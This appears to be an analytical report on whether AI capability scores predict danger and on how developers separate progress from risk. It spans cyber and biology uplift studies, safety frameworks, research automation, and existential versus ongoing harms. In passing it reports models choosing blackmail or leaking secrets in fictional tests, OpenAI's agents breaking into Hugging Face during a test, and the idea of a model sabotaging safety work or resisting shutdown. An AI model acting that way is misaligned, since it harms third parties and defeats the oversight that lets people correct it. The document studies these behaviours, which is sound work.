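A model that completes AISI's simulated attacks could still fail against a real company, because the simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. The danger also depends on price and safeguards. At list prices, an attempt at one of these attacks that used the full allowance of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with little money might prefer the weaker model, especially since they can remove its safeguards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends basing safety measures partly on whether a new ability changes the existing balance between attackers and defenders, which a capability score alone doesn't show.

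Biology provides a more direct test of whether ability leads to action. AI models now outperform human experts by up to 60% on some open-ended biology and chemistry questions, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models help beginners do laboratory work.

A randomised trial between June and August 2025 enrolled 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the techniques or the equipment. They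 also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a virus that carried a fluorescent protein. Together they stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

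In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

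The trial had too few successes to establish whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. The models it tested often produced wrong DNA sequences. A better model might not, and beginners could then get much further. But the main obstacle might be manual and visual skill, which better text would do little to improve. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Of the beginners who had AI, 40% never uploaded a photograph for it to examine, so beginners may also get better at using it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. No comparable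 trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so uplift from them is neither shown nor ruled out.

The effect of AI can also look much larger at the planning stage. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. Writing a plan is more like the exams on which models excel than carrying one out is. The two studies used different methods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an advantage in planning can shrink in the laboratory.

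Some harmful acts depend on what the model itself is inclined to do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two exams, MMLU and GPQA, with their behaviour. Models with higher scores were also better at customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between exam scores and avoiding these acts was −0.44 across 21 models, but weakened to −0.16 across a larger group of 40. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

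Small samples like these can mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it vanished with 18 models. Still, models from different companies behaved quite differently despite similar exam results, which is a reason to doubt that a general score could predict behaviour.

The evidence that dangerous abilities lead to harmful acts is limited, mostly because it is hard to collect. Some researchers are trying to model this link by converting benchmark scores into risk estimates. Until there are better data, a high score on a test of dangerous abilities is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not measure how much harm will follow.

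### Harms that AI already causes

Ren and colleagues found only weak correlations between general capability and most of their bias tests. Bias may have little to do with capability, or the tests may be poor. Desai and colleagues give reasons to suspect the tests. In one question from BBQ, a popular benchmark for stereotypes, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

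In another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model uses details such as race, gender and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and it scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. More capable models tended to do worse, perhaps because they had learned how unequal incomes are between groups. A higher progress score could therefore indicate less bias or more, depending on which of the two benchmarks one trusts.

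Safety scores don't reduce to a single factor as easily as capability scores do. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, one factor accounted for 47% of the variation and three accounted for 77%. One of the three was strictness, which helps a model refuse harmful requests but also makes it refuse harmless ones. Another combined avoiding misconceptions with performance on a set of questions that models should decline, and it was almost unrelated to strictness. A general capability score can hardly predict safety well if safety consists of several traits that aren't closely correlated.

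The evidence connecting general scores to ongoing harms is the weakest, because these benchmarks don't count harms. A sycophancy test can show that a model tends to agree with its users, but not how many distressed people came to believe something dangerous because a chatbot agreed with them. A general score might predict such harms indirectly if better chatbots attract more users, but a company can count its users without a capability scale.

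## How AI developers describe progress and risk separately

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use separate scales for progress and risk. Each has one set of terms for how far its models have come and another for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. They could use one scale for both if general ability predicted danger well enough.

The second set consists mainly of capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger safeguards or restrictions once a company judges that a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies. Most of the policies include such thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development plans.

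### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's newest terms for describing progress are ten cognitive faculties, set out by Burnell and colleagues. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

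The proposed test has three stages. First, testers give the system a range of private tasks for each faculty, in varied formats because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. An independent party checks the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. The tools matter because a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. Third, the testers turn the results into a profile of ten percentile scores and estimate the uncertainty of each. A system that beats the median person on nine faculties but not on memory would still have a significant weakness, and Burnell and colleagues would expect it to struggle with some real work.

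Google DeepMind sets out its terms for risk in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need for one of them. It has set levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm.

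Both documents cover persuasion. Burnell and colleagues list it among the social skills, define it as the ability to influence people's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, and note that it could count as harmful in some contexts. Under the risk framework, a model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. A model that persuades better than 99% of people would score very well on the first measure, but it might not reach the critical level if it were persuasive only in low-stakes settings such as retail sales. A less persuasive model might reach that level if it could talk to millions of voters at once.

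Before deciding whether to release a model that has reached a critical level, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, and whether other public models can do the same things. A cognitive profile would not include these factors.

Neither document uses the other's scale. Burnell and colleagues cite Levels of AGI but never mention critical capability levels, and Google DeepMind defines none of its critical or tracked levels by an AGI level or a cognitive profile. The closest link is Google DeepMind's use of general benchmark results to help decide whether an updated model needs a new risk assessment. A jump in general ability can therefore prompt an assessment, but it doesn't determine the outcome. The evidence on general scores supports little more reliance on them than this.

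Google describes the progress and risks of its latest model, Argon, largely in separate documents. The model card presents the benchmark results with a short safety summary, while a separate report covers safety and security. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the report. In the report, Google said it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information.

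*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues from the same company, is a counterexample. It sets the scope of safety work by a progress level, "Exceptional AGI", which is the 99th-percentile level on the grid of Morris and colleagues. The Frontier Safety Framework cites this paper for examples of safeguards, so the vocabularies of risk and progress are connected, though only through a footnote.

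A progress level can be useful in safety work without being very precise. Researchers can start preparing for Exceptional AGI without knowing whether any model is at the 98th percentile or the 99th. A threshold that might delay a release, however, requires a decision about whether a particular model has reached it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has described progress in several ways. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had an internal scale with five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that can help with invention) and organisations (AI that can do the work of an organisation). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would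 take a skilled researcher a few days.

These terms rank systems by the work they can do, not by the harm they could cause. An innovator that designs vaccines and one that designs nerve agents would be at the same stage. The charter does attach one safety commitment to AGI. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first.

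OpenAI assesses risk with its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In 2025 OpenAI stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and kept only High and Critical. Dropping the bottom levels loses less information on a risk scale than on a progress scale, provided that nobody would have acted differently at those levels.

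The first Critical rating came in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. That ability is a remarkable technical achievement as well as a risk, and OpenAI doesn't always keep the two apart. A few weeks earlier, it had described the Preparedness Framework as a guide for "identifying progress in capability" and then planning a response.

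OpenAI went much further on 30 November 2026, when its leaders proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. The standards would be based partly on perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

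To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a text one piece at a time and record the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. For *N* pieces with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>:

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

If a model gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations.

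One weakness of perplexity is that it depends on how a model divides text into pieces. If one model treats "sunflower" as a single piece with a probability of 1/16, and another splits it into "sun" and "flower" with a probability of 1/4 each, both give the whole word a probability of 1/16, but their perplexities are 16 and 4. Testers can correct for this, for instance by averaging over letters instead of pieces, but only if everyone uses the same method and the same text.

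Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Missing those improvements seems the worse problem for safety, because a model could become much better at planning an attack without any change in its perplexity score. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

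This proposal is the best evidence against the view that developers need wholly separate standards. OpenAI, a leading company, wants to use perplexity, a progress measure, to decide when safety checks happen, but not whether a model passes them. For the first threshold, it wants to test how well people can monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. This single standard would include both a progress measure and a risk measure, rather like the grid with its separate scale for autonomy.

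### AI that does AI research

Automated AI research is the hardest subject to describe separately as progress and as risk. A model that can do it is a milestone by almost any definition of progress, but it is also a danger because new abilities could arrive faster than people can develop safeguards for them. OpenAI says in a single sentence of its Preparedness Framework that self-improvement could unlock helpful capabilities faster and create new challenges for human control.

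All three developers nevertheless describe the milestone and the danger in different terms:

| Developer | Sign of progress | Danger threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | some parts of AI research are becoming automated | *Acceleration:* AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. *Automation:* AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
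| OpenAI | an automated research intern | *High:* like giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. *Critical:* a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | the share of research and development that Claude leads | AI that fits two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one |

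Anthropic's threshold is from the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when its models need stronger safeguards.

The thresholds are not interchangeable. If AI tripled the pace of progress for several months, that would meet Anthropic's twofold threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one, assuming the same baseline for both. Google's definition gives no figure, though a tripling would presumably count as substantial. OpenAI's milestone is also hard to compare with its own High threshold. A tireless intern who can work on a thousand tasks at once might be more useful to a research team than one excellent mid-career engineer, even though an intern sounds more junior.

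Anthropic has published a result of each kind. Its R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so these figures call for some caution. In September the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI.

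These findings look inconsistent at first, but simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Let *s* be the share of research time that AI takes over and *k* how many times faster it does that work. If the rest takes as long as before, and the pieces have to follow one another, then:

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

With *s* at 26% and *k* at 3, research goes 1.21 times as fast as before. Even if Claude did its share instantly, research would go only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Claude presumably helps with the other 74% too, but to double the overall pace with *k* at 3, that 74% would have to go about 1.8 times as fast.

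The formula also assumes that Claude takes over work people used to do, but some of Claude's work may be extra. Suppose the staff carry on with the same 100 projects at the same speed, and Claude leads 35 minor ones that nobody would have had time for. Claude's share is then 35 out of 135, or 26%, yet the original projects finish no sooner. The extra projects may turn out to be useful, but they could easily account for much less than 26% of the progress.

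Computing power is another limit, since a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of roughly ten each year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, which gives 11.25. If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms alone, each year would bring two years' worth of improvement, so the algorithm factor would rise from 3 to 9 and the total to 33.75. A tenfold gain would then take 7.9 months instead of 11.4, whereas doubling the overall pace would cut it to 5.7. Doubling the pace of one part of AI research therefore needn't double the pace of AI progress.

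The index helps track how work at Anthropic is changing, and it can move long before the overall pace of progress does. The doubling test is closer to what people fear, which is progress too fast for safeguards and laws to keep up with, but it is much harder to apply. Someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, separating AI's effect from that of new staff and computers, and then wait several months to see whether the speedup is "sustained."

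That delay is a good reason for a risk assessor to watch the index too. If she waits for proof of a sustained doubling, the acceleration she worries about will already have begun. For much the same reason, Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking indicators of research automation, which could help people forecast AI progress and perhaps even steer it. OpenAI's Critical threshold accounts for the delay by including an early sign, the superhuman research scientist, as an alternative to the fivefold speed-up.

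Speed is one risk, but a model that leads research might also hide a flaw in a safeguard or quietly do a safety experiment badly. Claude's 26% share doesn't show how much of the work involved safety or how carefully people checked it, and an assessor would want to know both.

Like Anthropic, Google reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report, presents both findings. The Frontier Safety Framework explains why the company can use evidence about its own progress here. When Google tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks, it has to allow for outsiders who might try harder than its testers. It doesn't expect any outsider to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a good guide to what the model can do. Evidence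 about progress and evidence about risk overlap more in AI research than in any other area, though they are still used to answer different questions.

### Needs, teams and money

The simplest explanation for the two vocabularies is that they meet different needs. Google can't use a percentile to decide when to strengthen security, and a weapons threshold doesn't help a researcher measure whether models' memory has improved. Persuasion and automated research both fit this explanation well.

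The separation may also have arisen because different teams wrote their documents without much thought for each other's terms. That can't fully explain it at Google DeepMind, where Legg and Dafoe co-wrote the grid, the cognitive framework and Shah and colleagues' safety paper, and Shah gave feedback on the cognitive framework. People who knew both vocabularies still kept them apart, which suggests they thought each had its own use.

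Commercial interest is harder to assess. Progress attracts customers and investors, while crossing a danger threshold costs money. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A company facing such costs has a motive to announce a milestone without letting it automatically trigger a threshold. But OpenAI did rate Astra Critical, which brought stricter safeguards, and it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. A danger rating can also advertise how powerful a model is, so the Critical rating may have had some commercial benefit too.

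The motive matters more because the thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and phrases like "may consider" let companies decide later.

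These marks are low partly because the field is young. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments rather than conduct, and did so before the 2026 revisions. They also found that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the vagueness was avoidable.

The newer documents still rely on subjective judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its April 2026 framework that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. thezvi calls the presentation of the thresholds in the Argon report sloppy and confusing. He accepts that weighing all the evidence together can work in a company with a strong safety culture, but he thinks it fails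 completely if those in charge only want to look safe. He finds the big developers' practical decisions reasonable so far.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, points out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities, the highest level on its scale. Astra reached that level in cybersecurity about sixteen months later. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it doesn't seem to have published a new version yet.

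Developers can also adjust their thresholds in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google likewise considers what other public models can do. A fair argument for this is that a second equally dangerous model may add little harm. However, Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure risk against each other, their standards could all weaken together. Each developer could justify its release by citing the previous one, without announcing a lower threshold.

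Different needs therefore explain fairly well why developers have separate vocabularies for progress and risk, and commercial interest may help explain why the one for risk leaves them so much discretion. When a company announces a milestone such as an automated research intern, it could state in the same document how close that brings it to its own danger threshold. Whether companies did this would give better evidence of their motives. It would require no new tests or shared standard, so a company that repeatedly declined would be hard to excuse on technical grounds.

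## How weighing existential and ongoing harms changes the standard

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic set their danger thresholds mostly for rare catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A company that worried more about unfair loan decisions would have set different thresholds. This follows from the third premise of the critics' argument, that the best language for risk depends on which harms matter most. The fourth premise is that people disagree about which harms those are, partly because they hold different values.

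To test the third premise, we can take each priority in turn and work out what a standard would have to record.

### Two standards

The best-known argument for putting existential risk first comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises the two claims behind it. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so a highly intelligent system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals call for some of the same steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might, without malice, kill people to stop them from switching it off or to turn their bodies into paperclips.

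A standard built on this argument would need several kinds of test. If intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, high exam scores don't show that a system is safe, so testers also have to find out whether it deceives them. If almost any goal gives a system reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources, they need to know how well it could do these things without human help. Tests of self-improvement would give some idea of how long people have to prepare. Tests of weapons-related knowledge would address the separate risk that people use AI to start a pandemic. All these tests have to come before release, because nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone. If money is short, it should go to testing the most capable models, since weaker ones are less likely to outwit people.

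Now suppose ongoing harms take priority. A bank's program screens a million loan applications and wrongly rejects 20,000 of them, or 2%. Of the applicants, 900,000 belong to a majority group, and the program wrongly rejects 9,000 of them, or 1%. The other 100,000 belong to a minority, and the program wrongly rejects 11,000 of them, or 11%. Someone who saw only the overall rate would not know that the minority's error rate is eleven times the majority's.

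This standard therefore needs error rates for each group, the number of people the program reaches, and a record of what happened to those it rejected. Most of this evidence exists only once the bank is using the program, because a laboratory test can't show who will apply or whether staff will correct mistakes. The program might be a simple set of rules, near the bottom of the Levels of AGI grid, so a standard limited to advanced models would miss it.

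| | Existential risk first | Ongoing harms first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | the most capable models | any system that affects many people or important decisions |
| Timing | before release | throughout use |
| Main evidence | tests of autonomy, deception, weapons-related knowledge and self-improvement | incidents, affected groups, error rates and reach |
| Who has the evidence | developers and specialist testers | companies that use the system, and the people it affects |
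| Likely blind spot | a weak system that harms many users | a danger that has never yet occurred |

The two standards have little in common, which supports the third premise. But most of the differences come from how the harms arise, not from how much people care about them. Someone who cared equally about both kinds of harm could ask for both sets of records, just as a hospital tracks infections and also installs fire alarms. Priorities become decisive when there isn't enough money for everything, or when somebody has to rank systems in a single order.

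The same event can also belong in both sets of records. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The break-in was both an incident that affected a real company and evidence about how well people can control AI systems.

### An invented ranking

Imagine that a regulator rates two systems from 0 to 10 for each kind of harm. A companion app with millions of users scores 8 for ongoing harm and 1 for existential risk. A frontier model, which only a few vetted organisations can use, scores 2 and 7. Let *w* be the weight on existential risk, between 0 and 1, and let ongoing harm have the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The totals are:

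- Companion app: 8(1 − *w*) + 1*w* = 8 − 7*w*
- Frontier model: 2(1 − *w*) + 7*w* = 2 + 5*w*

| Weight on existential risk (*w*) | Companion app | Frontier model | Investigate first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 6.6 | 3.0 | companion app |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | tie |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.0 | frontier model |

The order flips at *w* = 0.5. Two regulators could agree on all four scores and still disagree about which system to investigate first, and more testing wouldn't settle it. The fourth premise describes this kind of disagreement.

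A disagreement about facts can look like a disagreement about values. Suppose better tests reduce the frontier model's existential score from 7 to 3. Its total becomes 2 + *w*, and the order flips at *w* = 0.75. Before the tests, a regulator with a weight of 0.6 would have put the frontier model first, by 5.0 to 3.8. She would now put the app first, by 3.8 to 2.6, although her values haven't changed.

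Sometimes the weight makes no difference. A third system that scored 9 for ongoing harm and 8 for existential risk would rank first for any value of *w*. Regulators need to agree on a weight only when one system is worse for ongoing harm and the other is worse for existential risk.

### Adding unlike harms

To use the formula, we have to assume that points of ongoing harm and points of existential risk measure the same thing. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. We can sensibly add only the last, and it needs a unit. In her example, an AI system has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

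Measuring harm in money would let the regulator add the harm from medical errors to the harm from unfair loan decisions. But a figure based on liability claims leaves out patients who can't afford a lawyer, and there would be no claims at all after human extinction. Counting deaths instead would cover extinction but not discrimination.

The weight has no fixed meaning without a common unit. Suppose the regulator rates existential risk from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, so the app scores 10 and the frontier model 70. The order now flips at *w* = 1/11, or about 0.09. Giving the two harms "equal weight" therefore has no definite meaning until the regulator says what a point on each scale represents.

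Tiny probabilities of vast losses are another difficulty. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers' warnings about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated it at about 1 in 100.

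Price takes the safety of commercial flights, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths. By that measure alone, it is as bad as an app that is certain to kill 800 people. A 1 in 100 chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so comparing existential and ongoing harms requires at least a rough estimate of the probability of extinction.

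If future people count as well, the totals can become absurd. A one in a trillion chance of preventing a quadrillion future lives amounts to 1,000 lost lives, more than the 800 deaths from the app. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", because anyone could demand almost anything by describing a large enough loss. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable and that any practical response has to rely on experts, but he says it isn't relevant to AI at present because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5%.

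This answer works well for AI as a whole but less well for a standard that rates individual systems. The survey asked about human-level AI in general, and the probability that one particular model will cause extinction may be tiny. If a standard ignored any probability below a fixed floor, such as one in a billion, it would pass a thousand releases that each had a risk of one in two billion, although their combined risk would be about one in two million.

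Finally, the formula doesn't record who bears the harm. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) name two moral questions that may shape people's priorities, which are whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people and whether we should prioritize the worst off. A regulator who prioritizes the worst off would treat the app as more urgent if most of its users were poor or isolated, even if the total harm were the same. Someone who counts future people equally would give more weight to the frontier model. Neither can express her view by adjusting *w* alone, because each needs to know whom the systems affect.

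### The case for putting existential risk first

The strength of Bostrom's position is that an existential catastrophe would be permanent. A bank can compensate the applicants it wrongly rejected, and a government can change the law that allowed the rejections. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could correct anything, including the injustices that worry people today.

The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which leading AI scientists and company heads signed, makes a weaker claim than this argument. It reads in part: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't rank it above discrimination or fraud, so someone could sign it and still set *w* below 0.5.

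Critics reply that the catastrophe depends on a long chain of events. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines two 2025 publications, "AI 2027" and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". El Louadi reads both as predicting with near certainty that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He says both predictions depend on the same three steps: AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have lethal goals.

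If each link has a 20% probability once the previous one has happened, the probability of the whole chain is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. That is a serious objection to calling the catastrophe nearly certain. But 0.8% is still about 80,000 times Price's upper limit, so doubt about each link weakens the case for precaution much less.

Another reply is that we can't usefully work on such a distant problem. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. The comparison no longer fits well, since developers now test models for deception and for the ability to automate AI research. But it is still fair to ask whether such work is useful, because it is hard to tell how much these tests reduce the risk.

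### The case for putting ongoing harms first

The complaint that superintelligence distracts people from present problems is at least ten years old. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in a 2023 *Scientific American* essay, urging readers to focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". According to Hoes and Gilardi, critics like these argue that attention to speculative abilities distracts from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* explained that the image of an all-powerful machine helps these companies by encouraging investment and weakening arguments for regulation.

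The best reason for this priority is the quality of the evidence. An investigator can find the applicants the bank rejected. If the bank changes its program, she can check whether the program's error rate for the minority falls from 11% to 1%. Nobody can check so directly whether a safeguard has prevented a takeover, because the takeover might never have happened anyway.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres extend the criticism to AGI itself. They argue, as cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, that dreams of AGI lack a definite scope. Because a loan program has a known purpose, testers can list the decisions it will make and count its mistakes. They can't do this for a system that is supposed to do everything. Anyone who accepts this objection has a reason to write standards for particular uses of AI, even if they also worry about existential risk.

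Price thinks the *Nature* editors were wrong to dismiss existential risk as fearmongering, because ignoring a real danger would be much worse than taking a false one seriously. The danger could be real even if companies profit from talk of superintelligence. Price's argument supports taking existential risk seriously, but it doesn't show that this risk should come before ongoing harms, and he wants researchers to study both.

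The quality of the evidence is also a better guide to where we can measure success than to where the danger is greatest. A regulator who investigated only harms she could count would never investigate a danger that had not yet caused any.

### Do existential warnings distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June.

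Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were to occur within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

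The existential headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim is correct, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
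| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *p*-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, the only significant change is the increase in Study 1, which is the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. The fall in perceived impact in Study 2 fits the claim and narrowly misses the cut-off,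 but it didn't reappear in the larger Study 3.

Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they occurred. This is surprising because the existential outcomes were meant to be catastrophic, and it suggests that such ratings are a poor guide to how people would weigh the harms after careful thought.

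This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget present harms. In a University of Zurich article about the study, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the result to support the broader claim that concern about one AI danger doesn't usually replace concern about another.

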